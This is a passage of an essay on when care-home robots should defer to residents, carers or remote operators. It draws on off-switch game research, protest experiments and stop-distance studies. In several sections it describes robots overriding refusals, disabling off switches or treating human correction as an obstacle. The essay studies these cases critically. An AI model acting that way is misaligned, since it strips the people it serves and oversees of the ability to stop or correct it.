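A robot that leaves its off switch alone lets a person stop it, but an obedient robot also carries out whatever she orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and then does what seems best for her. They proved that if the robot's model of people is correct, the robot that interprets orders does at least as well on average, and that the two behave identically only if the person never gives a mistaken order. The worse her orders, the more she eventually gains from a robot that sometimes disobeys, although the robot also takes longer to learn what she wants.

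But the result depends on the robot's model, and Milli and colleagues expect any model of human preferences to be wrong somewhere. In their simulations, a robot given too many features to describe what the person cared about obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. When the robot had too few features, it obeyed too little and could do worse than the blindly obedient one.

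For instance, a care robot's model of what residents value might include safety, warmth and comfort but not privacy. A resident in the bathroom tells it to leave. No mixture of those three values would explain the order, so the robot classes it as a mistake and stays in case she slips. The less the robot's designers know about what residents value, the more often the robot will class residents' orders as irrational.

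Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey its first ten orders whatever they are, and work out for each one whether it would have obeyed had that order been its first. A robot that uses their preferred method of estimating preferences should find that it would have obeyed nearly all of them. If it finds otherwise, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In simulations, this check helped when the model was missing features and did no harm otherwise. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

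That advice suits a robot whose owner gives the orders and is also the person they affect. When a carer orders a robot to hold a resident, the order affects the resident, so if the robot obeys when in doubt, the resident bears the risk of a mistake.

### What the robot knows and the person doesn't

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, a human wants a robot assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system. The assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

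| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she does best to say no on the old version, where the average is −1, and yes on the new one, where it is +2, for an overall average of 1. The pair would average 1.75 if the assistant ran old-version code without asking and asked only about new-version code. So an assistant should sometimes not let her decide, even if it shares her goals and she is perfectly rational.

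If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could choose correctly in every case and the average would rise to 2. More generally, the paper shows that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. A robot that has seen a wet floor or a bleeding hand should therefore tell the carer before treating her ignorance as a reason to decide without her.

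A line of text on a phone conveys much less than the robot has observed, though. Garber and colleagues give examples in which a limited message, or a better-informed human, makes it best for the assistant to defer less. The expected result for the human and assistant together never gets worse, so deferring less does no harm within the model. But in a care home, where the robot's estimates may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed, it would also give people fewer chances to catch the errors.

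Other work questions the assumption that asking has no downside. *The Oversight Game* (2025) is about when to use limited human oversight without inferring what the human wants. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes one penalty for each question and another for each time the human steps in. In the worked example above, deferring to a carer who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 5. If calling her does 3 points of harm, deferring is no better than acting.

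Deference also fails when a robot treats its goal as settled. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that such a system has no reason to regard a human's intervention as a correction. If a home gives a robot the fixed goal of having everyone in bed by ten, the robot will treat a resident who wants to stay up as an obstacle, along with any carer who takes her side.

The last condition is the most awkward for an emotion-reading robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if a robot has other sources of information about what the person wants, it may do better to disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide. A robot that reads faces always has another source, so it could hear a resident say "no", look at her face and conclude that she doesn't mean it.

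### Two uses of the same fear

An affect estimate can enter the calculation in two places. A resident's fear can lower the probability that an action is good for her, because it suggests that something about the action is wrong. It can also raise *e*, the estimate of how often she chooses wrongly, on the grounds that frightened people don't think clearly. The same reading of fear therefore supports stopping in the first case and carrying on in the second.

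Take the action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and suppose the resident refuses it. If she errs 30 percent of the time, her refusal lowers the probability that the action is good:

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.39

The expected value of going ahead is now about −2.2, so the robot should stop. Now suppose the robot detects fear and raises *e* to 45 percent:

(0.6 × 0.45) / (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55) = 0.55

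The expected value of going ahead is about +1, so the robot carries on against her wishes. But if the robot also takes her fear as evidence that the action is probably bad for her, and lowers its starting probability from 0.6 to 0.4, the expected value falls to about −2.9. The outcome depends on which inferences the designer built in, and none of these numbers would be easy to measure.

A robot can also cause the fear it detects. If it moves too close, frightens a resident and then takes her fear as a reason to ignore her refusal, it is using the result of its own mistake to justify continuing. A designer can prevent this by never letting an affect estimate alone raise *e*. The three hypothetical cases below test that restriction.

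### A frightened refusal of medication

A robot brings a resident her evening tablet. She pulls back and says, "No, take it away." The robot's estimate is "fear, 0.8".

She may be afraid of choking, or of the robot. She may have noticed that the tablet is a different colour from yesterday's, so her refusal could prevent a serious error. In each case, her fear is a reason to stop and find out what is wrong. It shows very little about whether she understands what the tablet is for, since a person can be terrified of an injection and still fully understand it.

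The robot should move away and tell the carer that she refused, what she said and that she seemed frightened. For many medicines, a short delay does little harm and somebody can offer the tablet again. Some doses, such as insulin or drugs for Parkinson's disease, can't wait long, so the robot should call the carer sooner, but it still shouldn't press her to take them.

If she instead says "no" in a level voice and the robot estimates "calm, 0.95", her refusal should count just as much. Otherwise residents would have to look upset before the robot acted on a refusal, and those with masked faces couldn't.

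### Delirium

Delirium is sudden confusion, often caused by an infection or a medicine, that can change within hours. Suppose a resident who was lucid at lunch believes by evening that the staff are poisoning him. He tells the robot not to touch him or call anyone.

There is a good case for discounting what he says, because it may not reflect what he would want if he were well. That case rests on the sudden change, the content of his beliefs and perhaps a nurse's assessment. His fear adds little to it, since a man who really was being poisoned would also be afraid.

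What the robot does after discounting his instructions also matters. The off-switch game has only one human, so a robot that doesn't trust him can only act alone. In a care home it can turn to somebody else. If he is wrong half the time, deferring to him is worth 1 in the worked example and acting alone is worth 2. Calling a carer who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 4, after subtracting 1 for the harm done by the call. So the robot should follow his instruction about touching but not the one about calling. Doubt about a person's judgement is a reason to find someone with better judgement, and a robot with an affect classifier probably doesn't have it.

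Some people with delirium become quiet and drowsy. They might agree to everything the robot proposes, and an affect classifier might label them calm. If delirium makes a resident's refusals unreliable, it makes their agreement unreliable too. Any rule that discounts what residents say should therefore apply to both. If the robot questions residents' judgement only when they disagree with it, the rule is a pretext for overriding them.

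### An angry carer's order

A carer struggling to change a resident's dressing might shout "Get out of the way!" or "Hold her arms down!" at the robot.

The carer's anger could mean that the matter is urgent, that the robot is in her way or that she is losing her temper with the resident. The robot could also have misread concentration as anger. It does not need to know which of these is true in either version. Whether she asks rudely or politely, it should move out of the way, because moving does no harm, and it should refuse to hold the resident down unless the home has decided in advance that robots may do so.

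The carer's tone matters more for orders in between, such as "Put her back to bed, now." Anger might then be a reason for the robot to check that the resident agrees, or to ask whether the carer wants a colleague to help. It would be a poor reason to report the carer for abuse, because the robot's reading of her emotions could often be wrong.

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) simulated a case close to this one in *When Robots Say No*. A simulated person gives a robot orders, some of them dangerous, and the robot can obey, refuse in several styles, ask for clarification or propose something else. The robot also receives the person's mood as a number. Removing that number raised the share of dangerous orders that the robot obeyed with harmful results from 1.7 to 3.1 percent. With unfamiliar simulated people and added disturbances, removing it raised the share from 9.9 to 12.0 percent.

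These results support using affect, but the robot did not have to read a person's face, and the designers had written the rules by which the person's mood changed. The paper is also unclear about how a negative mood should affect the robot's decisions. In the text, it makes the robot more likely to refuse, but in the formula it raises the level of risk above which the robot refuses, which would make refusal less likely. A carer's bad temper would therefore either protect the resident or expose her to more risk, depending on which version the robot followed.

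### Rules that don't bend

A designer could avoid many of these difficulties by giving the robot unconditional rules, such as stopping when anyone tells it to and not touching a person who has refused. These rules sometimes give the wrong result. A robot that weighed each case could in principle do better, but in practice that depends on how well it recognises the exceptions.

Suppose residents refuse the robot's touch 100 times. In 5 of these cases, going ahead would do 10 points of good, and in the other 95 it would do 10 points of harm. A robot that weighs each case recognises 4 of the 5 exceptions, but wrongly overrides 10 percent of the other refusals. Compared with a robot that always stops, it gains 40 points and loses 95. It would do better than that robot only if it wrongly overrode fewer than about 4 percent of the refusals it should respect. False alarms cause the same problem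 when a robot tries to detect rare distress, but here a false alarm means touching someone against their will.

Rules can also use triggers that are easier to detect than fear, such as the word "stop" or an arm pulling away. Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation shows why ease of detection matters. When their robot had a rule against obeying high-risk orders, 8.3 percent of dangerous orders in the harder tests still led to harm, compared with 9.9 percent without the rule. Kuzmenko and Shvai claim in their summary that such rules eliminate unsafe compliance, but their results don't support this, probably because the robot applied the rule to a noisy estimate of the risk.

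A resident can also learn that "stop" works every time. If the robot can overrule her, she has to guess how it will assess her, and she may be more frightened of it.

The off-switch game leaves out another reason to give way. It treats a refusal only as evidence about what is good for the person, but an adult who understands what she is refusing is normally entitled to refuse a tablet that would do her good. Someone who forces it on her wrongs her even if the tablet helps. A designer could add a fixed penalty for overriding a refusal, but a large enough estimate of the benefit would outweigh it, whereas an unconditional rule would leave the decision with her.

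*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds something similar into a system's goals, and proves that a small fixed set of goals is enough to make a system accept correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. Part of the proof counts an off switch as working only if a human's "off" command leaves the system off. But a humanoid may fall when it loses power, so "stop" has to mean that it ends what it is doing and holds a safe position, whatever stop function the law may also require.

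Some exceptions remain hard, such as when a resident who has refused to be touched trips beside the robot and catching her would break the rule. A home could write that exception in advance, with a trigger as observable as a fall, and ask residents what they would prefer. Letting the robot decide in the moment what counts as an emergency would bring back the problem the rule was meant to solve.

The rules should also cover only movement and touch, where mistakes do the most harm. The robot should remain free to call a human after any refusal, because otherwise a delirious man who told it to stop calling could cut himself off from help. It can still weigh each case when it chooses what to say, how close to stand and how urgently to call.

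### A robot that protests

A robot can object to an order without refusing it, and leave the decision with the person who gave it. Briggs and Scheutz argue in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* that a plain refusal may not stop the person, who may use an override or get what they want by other means, so the robot should also try to change their mind.

In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, Briggs and Scheutz report three experiments with a Nao, a small humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. The participants were students at Tufts University. Each watched the robot finish a tower of red cans and say it was proud of it. The participant then had to order the robot to knock down at least one of three towers, knowing that the more cans fell, the better.

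When told to knock down the red tower, the protesting robot said it had just built the tower. The second time, it said how hard it had worked. The third time, it cried "Please, no!", knelt and made sobbing noises. After the fourth order it obeyed, walking slowly with its head down. In the third experiment, a different robot had built the tower, and the Nao protested on that robot's behalf.

| Experiment | Robot's behaviour | Participants | Left the red tower standing |
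|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No protest | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | Protest about its own tower | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | Protest about its own tower | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | Protest about another robot's tower | 14 | 7 |

Across the experiments, about half of the participants whose robot protested spared the tower. Only the first experiment included a group without protest, and its comparison is weak evidence, with p = 0.043 on a one-sided test and about 0.09 on a two-sided one. In the second experiment, one of the eight participants who spared the tower never ordered the robot to knock it down and so never heard the protest. The paper's discussion implies a count of seven.

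The robot's protest made people less comfortable giving the order. On a nine-point scale, participants in the first experiment rated their comfort at 5.0 with the protest and 8.5 without it. Eight of the ten who heard the protest turned to another tower at least for a while, and the other two had left the red one until last. Some tried to bargain, and one rebuilt the yellow tower in front of the red one to trick the robot into knocking over both. But those who gave in were not significantly more uncomfortable than those who insisted, so it is unclear why the protest worked on some and not others.

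Participants in these experiments had little to lose by leaving a pile of cans standing. A carer with six residents to wash might take less notice of a protest, or resent it more. Even in the experiments, participants who insisted found the robot more annoying than did those who gave in. The robot's protests combined reasons with sobbing, so the experiments can't show which part mattered. They also didn't include a robot that simply refused, so they can't show whether protesting worked better than refusal.

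More importantly, they measured how often people gave in, not whether giving in was right. In the worked example, deferring to a carer who errs 30 percent of the time is worth 3. If the robot's protest leads her to reverse half of her wrong decisions but only a tenth of her right ones, her error rate falls to 22 percent and deferring is worth 3.8. If it leads her to reverse half of all her decisions, right or wrong, her error rate rises to 50 percent and deferring is worth only 1. Protest helps if it gives her information she lacked, such as "She said no, and she is holding her wrist," but does harm if it merely makes her feel bad.

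In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, Scheutz warns that a machine which displays feelings it doesn't have can exploit people's emotions and draw them into one-sided attachments. A care robot should therefore not sob. But he also notes that an absence of feeling can hurt, as when a robot helps an elderly woman out of bed and shows no reaction to her pain. A robot can acknowledge her pain without pretending to be in pain itself.

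An emotional appeal may not be necessary. Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people to rate written scenes in which a robot received a dangerous request. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in the robot at 2.84 if it obeyed, 6.11 if it refused with an expression of concern and 6.20 if it refused and offered a safer alternative. The participants were mostly young Ukrainians. Every request was plainly dangerous, so the study doesn't show how people react when a robot objects without good reason.

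If a carer's order breaks no rule but seems unwise, it is probably enough for the robot to object once. It should say what it has noticed, suggest an alternative and then do as the carer says. If the order would break a rule, such as an order to hold down a resident who has refused care, the robot should decline, explain why and call another person. If a resident refuses a tablet, the robot may explain once what the tablet is for, but if the robot begs or looks hurt, she might take the tablet just to comfort the robot.

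## Which human should decide

A rule that "a human decides" settles little when several people could decide and would probably give different instructions. If a resident wants to go out at 3 a.m. and the carer would rather she stayed in, a robot at the front door could defer to either of them. The home may also be able to reach her daughter, an on-call doctor, or a contracted company whose remote operators can steer the robot.

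Four questions help compare the people who could decide: how well they know the resident, whether they have the right to make the decision, whether they can act in time, and whether they will have to answer for the result.

| | Knowledge of the resident | Right to decide | Ability to act in time | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Knows what she wants, but may be confused about the hour or the danger | Yes, about her own life, if she understands the decision | Already there | Lives with the result |
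| Carer on duty | Good, or almost none if she is from an agency | Over daily care, within the home's rules | Minutes, if she is free | Answers to the home |
| Family | Best on her past and habits, weaker on this week | Only if the resident or the law has given it to them | By phone, if awake | Mostly informal |
| Clinician | Knows her illnesses and medicines | Over what treatment to offer | By phone, often after a wait | Answers to the profession |
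| Remote operator | Little beyond what the cameras show | Over the robot's movements | Seconds, but only through the robot | Answers to a company, perhaps a distant one |

### Five people and one door

Suppose the resident worked in a bakery for thirty years and got up at three every morning. Her daughter knows this, so she is the most likely to guess why her mother is at the door. The resident has the right to decide whether to go out, provided she understands that it is dark and freezing. The operator can speak to her within seconds, while the carer is still lifting someone at the other end of the building. But the manager and the family will question the carer, not the operator, in the morning. The doctor ranks behind someone else on knowledge of the resident, the right to decide, speed and accountability, unless the confusion began that evening and could be delirium. Medical knowledge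 would then matter more than knowledge of her past.

A home can correct some of these mismatches in advance. The daughter can tell the staff about the bakery, so that whoever is awake later can use the information. The home can also use a rota to make one person accountable for each night. A fast response is harder to arrange when someone has to help in person, because that person must be nearby. The home also has no authority to give the right to decide to whoever answers first.

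Without the question of rights, the choice would often fall on the remote operator. Suppose the robot needs to find out within two minutes why the resident is up, and a late answer is worthless. The figures are invented:

| | Answers in time | Correct if she answers | Correct and in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Carer | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Operator | 95% | 55% | 52% |
| Operator with the daughter's notes | 95% | 75% | 71% |

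The operator does best because she is awake and at her desk, and giving her the daughter's notes helps far more than trying to wake the daughter. This is a good reason to have operators answer questions of fact. If the operator works out that the resident is looking for the toilet, she can have the robot show the resident the way. But if she concludes that the resident would be safer indoors, she has no right to keep the resident there, even though she may well be correct.

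The home should first settle who is entitled to make a decision, then choose the best informed or the quickest of those people. The people entitled to decide will vary even within one episode. The resident can say whether she wants the toilet or company. The operator can back the robot away if it is crowding her. She and the carer can decide whether she sits up in the lounge for an hour. Keeping her indoors against her will needs the agreement of at least the carer, and in many places of somebody with formal legal authority.

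### What carers want to hear about

For *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 people who support people with dementia. Four were relatives, three were professional carers and the other seven included nurses and an occupational therapist. Ten wanted the robot to involve a carer in certain situations, such as danger or uncertainty, and six wanted it to notify them directly and promptly. Eight said that disorientation was a particular problem at night, when few staff are on duty and families are away. One described how a resident might get from bed to the front door with nobody to stop them.

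The carers also said they leave much of residents' confusion uncorrected. Correcting a resident can overwhelm or anger her, so they sometimes go along with what she believes or say nothing. If the woman at the door thinks she is late for the bakery, telling her that she retired twenty years ago may be the worst thing the robot could do. Akinrintoyo and Salomons advise against corrections for this reason. Yet one professional carer suggested the robot could say it was dark and not time to get up, which is also a correction. Another thought residents might accept correction better from a machine than from staff who correct them all the time. The study consisted only of interviews, so it can't show who is right.

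Seven interviewees said that whether a system stays in use depends heavily on how much carers will put up with. That makes it hard to justify having the robot call at every uncertainty. In the earlier example, the 800 readings produced about 78 alarms in a night, not counting readings that were merely doubtful. As one workable compromise, the robot could call when it is unsure about something that could injure the resident, and deal with lesser doubts by asking her or waiting a little.

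A mental health practitioner in the study thought it would be better all round if the robot could get a person back to bed without disturbing the carer. That may often be true, but it leaves out whether the person wants to go back to bed. Nobody with dementia took part in the interviews, and Akinrintoyo and Salomons acknowledge that people who have it may see things differently.

In a private home, the person who knows the resident best may be the one the robot should most avoid waking. One family carer told the researchers, "I just can't do it anymore, nights are the worst." A robot that rings this carer whenever its confidence is low takes away the sleep it was supposed to protect. It may be better for the robot to call a paid night service that has read the family's notes first, and then the family if the matter is serious.

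### When the resident says no

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, did interview residents of a Swiss nursing home, but only five. They also spoke to eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. They asked about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. For each of the robot's tasks, the interviewees chose the three most important of 14 values, such as safety, privacy and autonomy, and explained why.

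Everyone agreed that if a resident refused to go to therapy, her refusal should stand. All the groups except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade her first. One therapist said staff always try at least twice and judge from the resident's reaction whether to say more, but wondered whether a robot could pick up such nuances. The therapists also wanted the robot to tell them about refusals. This arrangement leaves the decision to the resident and informs staff in time to talk to her about it. The robot can accept and report her refusal without knowing why she refused or how she feels.

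The agreement ended over whether residents could walk back from therapy alone. Some residents preferred to, but one carer objected that some of them can't judge the danger and that safety comes first in such cases. Zhong and Schmiedel cite earlier focus groups in which older adults and carers similarly ranked autonomy above other values except where safety was at risk. They propose that the robot negotiate with the resident, accept her decision and then notify the staff, who can intervene if necessary.

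That should work in a corridor in the afternoon, where a carer can catch up with her. At the front door at night, the resident may be outside before anyone reads the message. Missing a therapy session is also a much smaller loss than getting lost in the snow. The Swiss finding therefore supports respecting refusals of ordinary care, but it doesn't settle what should happen when respecting a resident's choice could kill her. In those cases, the robot has to call for help as soon as she gets up, so that a human can reach her before she opens the door.

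Notifying the staff also has a drawback. One resident expected the robot to keep whatever she told it private. The carers generally accepted confidentiality but made an exception for information about residents' physical and mental condition. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot ask a resident for consent before it reports that she is unwell. A resident in acute distress can hardly consider such a request, so it would be better to ask her on a calm day what the robot may report at night, and to whom.

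Even among professionals, which group receives a decision can determine the answer. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study in which Kim and colleagues asked about a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. The medical staff worried about the person's dignity and wanted the robot to stop filming as soon as it was asked to. The carers considered the observation necessary for their work, even if it infringed on dignity and autonomy. A designer who chooses which group receives such requests therefore decides, in effect, the outcome of most of them.

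### Answering for a robot's mistakes

Carers want humans to remain responsible, but they are less sure which humans should be. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), 298 people with healthcare backgrounds watched short videos of four robots: one that delivers supplies, one that lifts patients into bed, one that measures vital signs and an exoskeleton that helps people walk. About half of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in Mexico or Chile.

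They generally liked the robots, giving them average overall ratings of 5.5 to 6.6 out of 7. They were much less certain that they would use one within two years, with ratings of 3.5 to 4.9. The robot that lifts patients into bed scored lower for usefulness than the delivery and vital-signs robots, which suggests people are warier when a robot handles a patient's body.

In their written answers, participants frequently said that robots should support carers and not replace them, that staff should be able to intervene, and that carers should remain responsible for decisions about a patient's health. But several also asked whether the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer would be to blame if a robot malfunctioned, for example during a transfer. These positions are compatible only if the carer can influence what the robot does. One participant pointed out that the lifting robot spares the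 carer physical effort but may not save her any time, because somebody still has to watch it throughout.

A night carer nominally in charge of a robot three corridors away is in a worse position than the nurse beside the lifting machine, because she would be accountable for decisions she doesn't see. If a home wants to hold her responsible, it should give her a view of what the robot is doing, time to respond and a way to stop it. Otherwise, responsibility belongs with whoever decided to run the robot at night with one carer on duty.

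Londoño and colleagues showed videos to participants recruited online, and none of the robots was described as reading emotions. Participants in both groups were sceptical about robots in psychiatric and children's wards, because patients there might not understand what the robot was and could become frightened. The same worry applies to dementia care, which is a reason to have someone nearby who can explain the robot or take it away.

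### An expert by appointment

The company 1X sells NEO, a humanoid robot for private homes, with a remote operator as part of the product. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot in 2025, it performed no tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). 1X has since released software that it hopes will reduce the need for human help.

SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, describes how these "expert" sessions are supposed to work. The expert, a 1X employee in the United States, wears a virtual-reality headset to see through two cameras in the robot's head and control its movements. The owner has to schedule the session and then let the expert in by voice or phone. Light rings in place of the robot's ears change colour while the expert is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms such as the bedroom or bathroom as off limits.

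These are sensible protections for someone who wants help with housework, but nearly all of them would make the expert a poor receiver for a resident in distress:

- A resident can't schedule being frightened. A reviewer quoted by The Jerusalem Post likewise said that owners had to book human-controlled tasks in advance through the app.
- If the software blurs the resident, the expert can't see her face and may miss other signs that she is in pain.
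- If the bedroom and bathroom are off limits, the robot can't go where many night-time problems begin.
- A coloured light means something only to a person who remembers what it stands for. A resident with dementia may believe that she is talking to the robot when she is talking to a stranger.

The robot owner's consent isn't necessarily the resident's. A care home would own its robot, and a robot in a private house might belong to a son who lives elsewhere. Either owner could let an operator into a room where the resident doesn't want to be seen.

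Loosening the protections in emergencies would make the operator more useful, but it would also let strangers see people at their most vulnerable. The home could ask the resident in advance whether an operator may see her face during a crisis, and limit access to a few operators she has met. According to SMARTmania, owners can also steer NEO themselves from anywhere in the world with a phone and a headset, so a resident's daughter could be the remote operator. She would know her mother far better than an employee would, but at night she would respond only after waking up and finding the headset, and she might see more of her mother's life than her mother would like.

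Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sends remotely piloted humanoids to clean people's homes. A reporter from MIT Technology Review booked a visit without at first disclosing that they were a journalist. According to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was over. A co-founder said that heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings, so we can infer little from these two visits about how often such failures occur.

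They do illustrate how a fault at the operator's end can disable a robot in someone else's home. A robot that stalls while cleaning is a nuisance, but one that stalls while a resident is holding its arm could leave her stranded or make her fall. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that, in addition to using operators, Tau requires an adult to stay at home for the whole visit and rules out any task that involves medication. A resident with dementia who lives alone would meet the requirement for an adult at home, but she couldn't provide the backup that such a policy presumably assumes.

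### Stopping a robot on the spot

Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027), in *CALM*, measured when people override a humanoid walking towards them. Forty-one adults, with an average age of 25, each sat in a chair while a 1.18-metre robot approached from 3.5 metres away at 0.4 metres per second. They clicked a mouse to stop it at the closest distance that still felt comfortable, and repeated this with four arm positions in both a narrow room and a wide one.

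| Robot's arms | Reach in front of its body | Average final distance (narrow / wide room) | Distance that 80% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging down | 0 cm | 62 / 66 cm | 88 cm |
| Bent | 25 cm | 68 / 76 cm | 118 cm |
| Partly extended | 35 cm | 76 / 79 cm | 126 cm |
| Fully extended | 45 cm | 98 / 98 cm | 147 cm |

Four in five participants would let the robot come at least as close as the distance in the last column. The researchers measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, so the increase partly reflects the space the arms take up. They can't say whether participants were reacting to the hands or to the robot's posture as a whole.

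A robot that approaches someone with its arms held out to help is therefore using the posture in which people stop it soonest. Gao and colleagues calculated that if it paused at 1.47 metres and lowered its arms, it could then come as close as 1.10 metres while keeping the predicted share of people who would stop it below 20 percent. They didn't test this on people, who might find it unnerving to see a robot stop, lower its arms and advance again.

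The narrow room made participants less comfortable, and 36 of the 41 said they felt more constrained by the robot there. But the room had no detectable effect on where they stopped it. A person may put up with a robot that bothers her, so a designer shouldn't treat the absence of an override as evidence that she is content, let alone that she consents.

Older residents may also need more time. If a resident reacted two seconds later than these participants, the robot would come 80 centimetres closer. With its arms down, it would on average have reached her chair. She might have no button within reach, or might not know that she could stop the robot. The distances in the table are therefore a minimum for care, and the robot should slow down or stop by itself well before it gets that close. Staff should also check how each resident can stop it, whether by speaking, raising a hand or pressing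 something.

Stopping a robot requires less knowledge and authority than directing it. A visitor who sees it frightening a resident can justifiably stop it without knowing the resident's medical history. If the visitor is mistaken, the resident usually goes without the robot's help until a carer comes. So anyone present should be able to stop the robot, even if only the resident and staff can restart it. The main exception is a robot bearing someone's weight, which should hold still and not let go.

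A person who is with the robot should also be able to overrule the remote operator. She can see things the cameras miss, and she may be the one the robot touches. Her stop command has to work inside the robot, because if it went through the operator's equipment, a fault there could disable both her control and the operator's.

### Meaningful human control

An operator may have access to every control and still not be in control in a sense that matters to the resident. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define that sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" had come up in debates about autonomous weapons, where many people worried that a soldier who merely approves a machine's targets isn't really deciding anything. The two philosophers proposed two conditions for such control, *tracking* and *tracing*.

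Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons, or the facts that bear on them, change. For example, the resident might come to the front door one night looking for the toilet and another night setting off for the bakery. If the operator sees the same blurred figure both times and steers the same way, the robot's behaviour doesn't depend on what the resident needs, although a human gave every command. A robot that nobody is steering could do better if it follows a good care plan that she, her daughter and a nurse wrote together, and asks her where she is going.

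The condition leaves open whose reasons count. A robot could respond perfectly to a manager's wish for quiet nights and few accidents by keeping every resident in bed. It would be under human control, but not control the residents could accept. The right to decide therefore has to come before speed or convenience in choosing who receives a decision. When a decision concerns a resident's own life, the robot should track her reasons first, including those she expressed before she became confused.

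Tracing means that somebody involved in designing or using the system can properly answer for what it does. That person has to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and know that others can legitimately hold them responsible. An experienced operator may understand the robot better than a carer does, because she knows how it moves and where it tends to fail. But recognising her responsibility is harder if she connects to a different home every ten minutes and sees her job as steering.

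Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that at least one suitable person exist in the chain. An engineer at the manufacturer might qualify. That helps establish responsibility afterwards, but the engineer can't help a resident who is walking out of the door. In care, it seems reasonable to also require that one of the people who can answer for the robot be reachable while it is acting.

A remote operator could probably meet both conditions for a limited set of decisions. She would have to work regularly with the same home, read the residents' notes before connecting, see enough of the resident to notice pain, and have a direct line to the carer. The home would need a record of who was steering and when. She could then reasonably decide how close the robot stands, what it says, and whether to try taking the resident to the toilet first. She would be a poor choice to decide about medicines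 or keeping somebody indoors, since she can't examine the resident and usually has no authority over the resident's care.

An operator like this would cost much more than one who looks after dozens of homes at once, and a home might do better to spend the money on a second night carer. If the home can't find one, the operator may be the only person who answers at 3 a.m. She should keep the resident company through the robot while she keeps trying to reach someone who can come in person.

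## How the boundary is written into designs, standards and law

A care home can decide who makes which decisions, but its robot follows only the instructions written into it. Those instructions must also meet the safety standards and laws that apply where the home is. As of December 2026, the law in the European Union and China mostly covers stopping machines, limiting what they may infer about people, and preventing users from becoming dependent on them. It covers much less about when a machine must call a human, so developers and homes still have to write most of the deference boundary themselves.

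### A specification for the front door

A usable specification lets a developer build the robot's behaviour and an inspector check it without guessing what the home meant. The specification below is for the resident who gets up at 3 a.m. Her care plan records that she worked in a bakery and that she once went outside at night. The details and numbers are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Triggers | Any one of these: she leaves her bed between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m.; she touches the front door; she falls; she says that something hurts or asks for a person; while she is up, the estimated chance of serious distress exceeds 5 percent. A reading of "calm" cancels none of them. |
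| Receiver | The night carer. A remote operator who has read the care plan may direct the robot's speech and movements, but nothing else. |
| Information sent | A short text without pictures: "Room 12 is up and walking to the front door. She says she is late for work. She used to start at the bakery at three." Any affect estimate comes last, marked as a guess. |
| Deadline | The carer has 30 seconds to accept by tapping or speaking. Opening the message does not count. |
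| Waiting behaviour | The robot stays two metres away with its arms down, greets her by name and asks whether she is looking for the toilet. It does not correct her, touch her or stand in her way. |
| Fallback | After 30 seconds, the robot calls the on-call colleague and the operator together and keeps ringing the carer. If the resident goes outside, it alerts everyone on the home's emergency list and keeps her in view for as long as it can move safely. |
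| Return of control | When the carer arrives and says "I have her", the robot stops talking and backs away. It resumes only when she tells it to. |
| Log | The times of each trigger, call, acceptance and arrival; what the robot said and did; who had control; what the carer found. No video. |

The deadline depends on the building. Suppose the resident takes a minute to get from her bed to her bedroom door, and another minute to walk the 30 metres to the front door. If the robot calls as she leaves her bed and the carer is 90 seconds away at the far end of the building, the carer has 30 seconds to accept the call and set off. If the robot waited until the resident touched the front door, the carer would arrive 90 seconds later even if she answered at once.

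The home may find from this arithmetic that it can't keep its promise. A carer who is holding up another resident can't leave within 30 seconds, and the on-call colleague may be further away. It is better for a manager to discover this while planning than for a carer to do so at night. The home could then put a second person on duty, or make the front door open onto an enclosed garden.

Some calls will also be unnecessary if the robot calls whenever the resident gets up. If she goes to the toilet twice a night, the robot can send "She has gone to the bathroom, no need to come" as soon as she turns that way. Two short interruptions a night seem acceptable for someone who has walked out before, but they would be hard to justify for all forty residents. This trigger therefore belongs in her care plan, not in the robot's factory settings.

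The message begins with what the robot observed because the carer can use those facts even if the robot has misjudged the resident's feelings. The carer would learn less from "Frightened, 0.7" than from "late for work", and might expect a frightened woman when the resident is impatient.

### Fixed rules and learned thresholds

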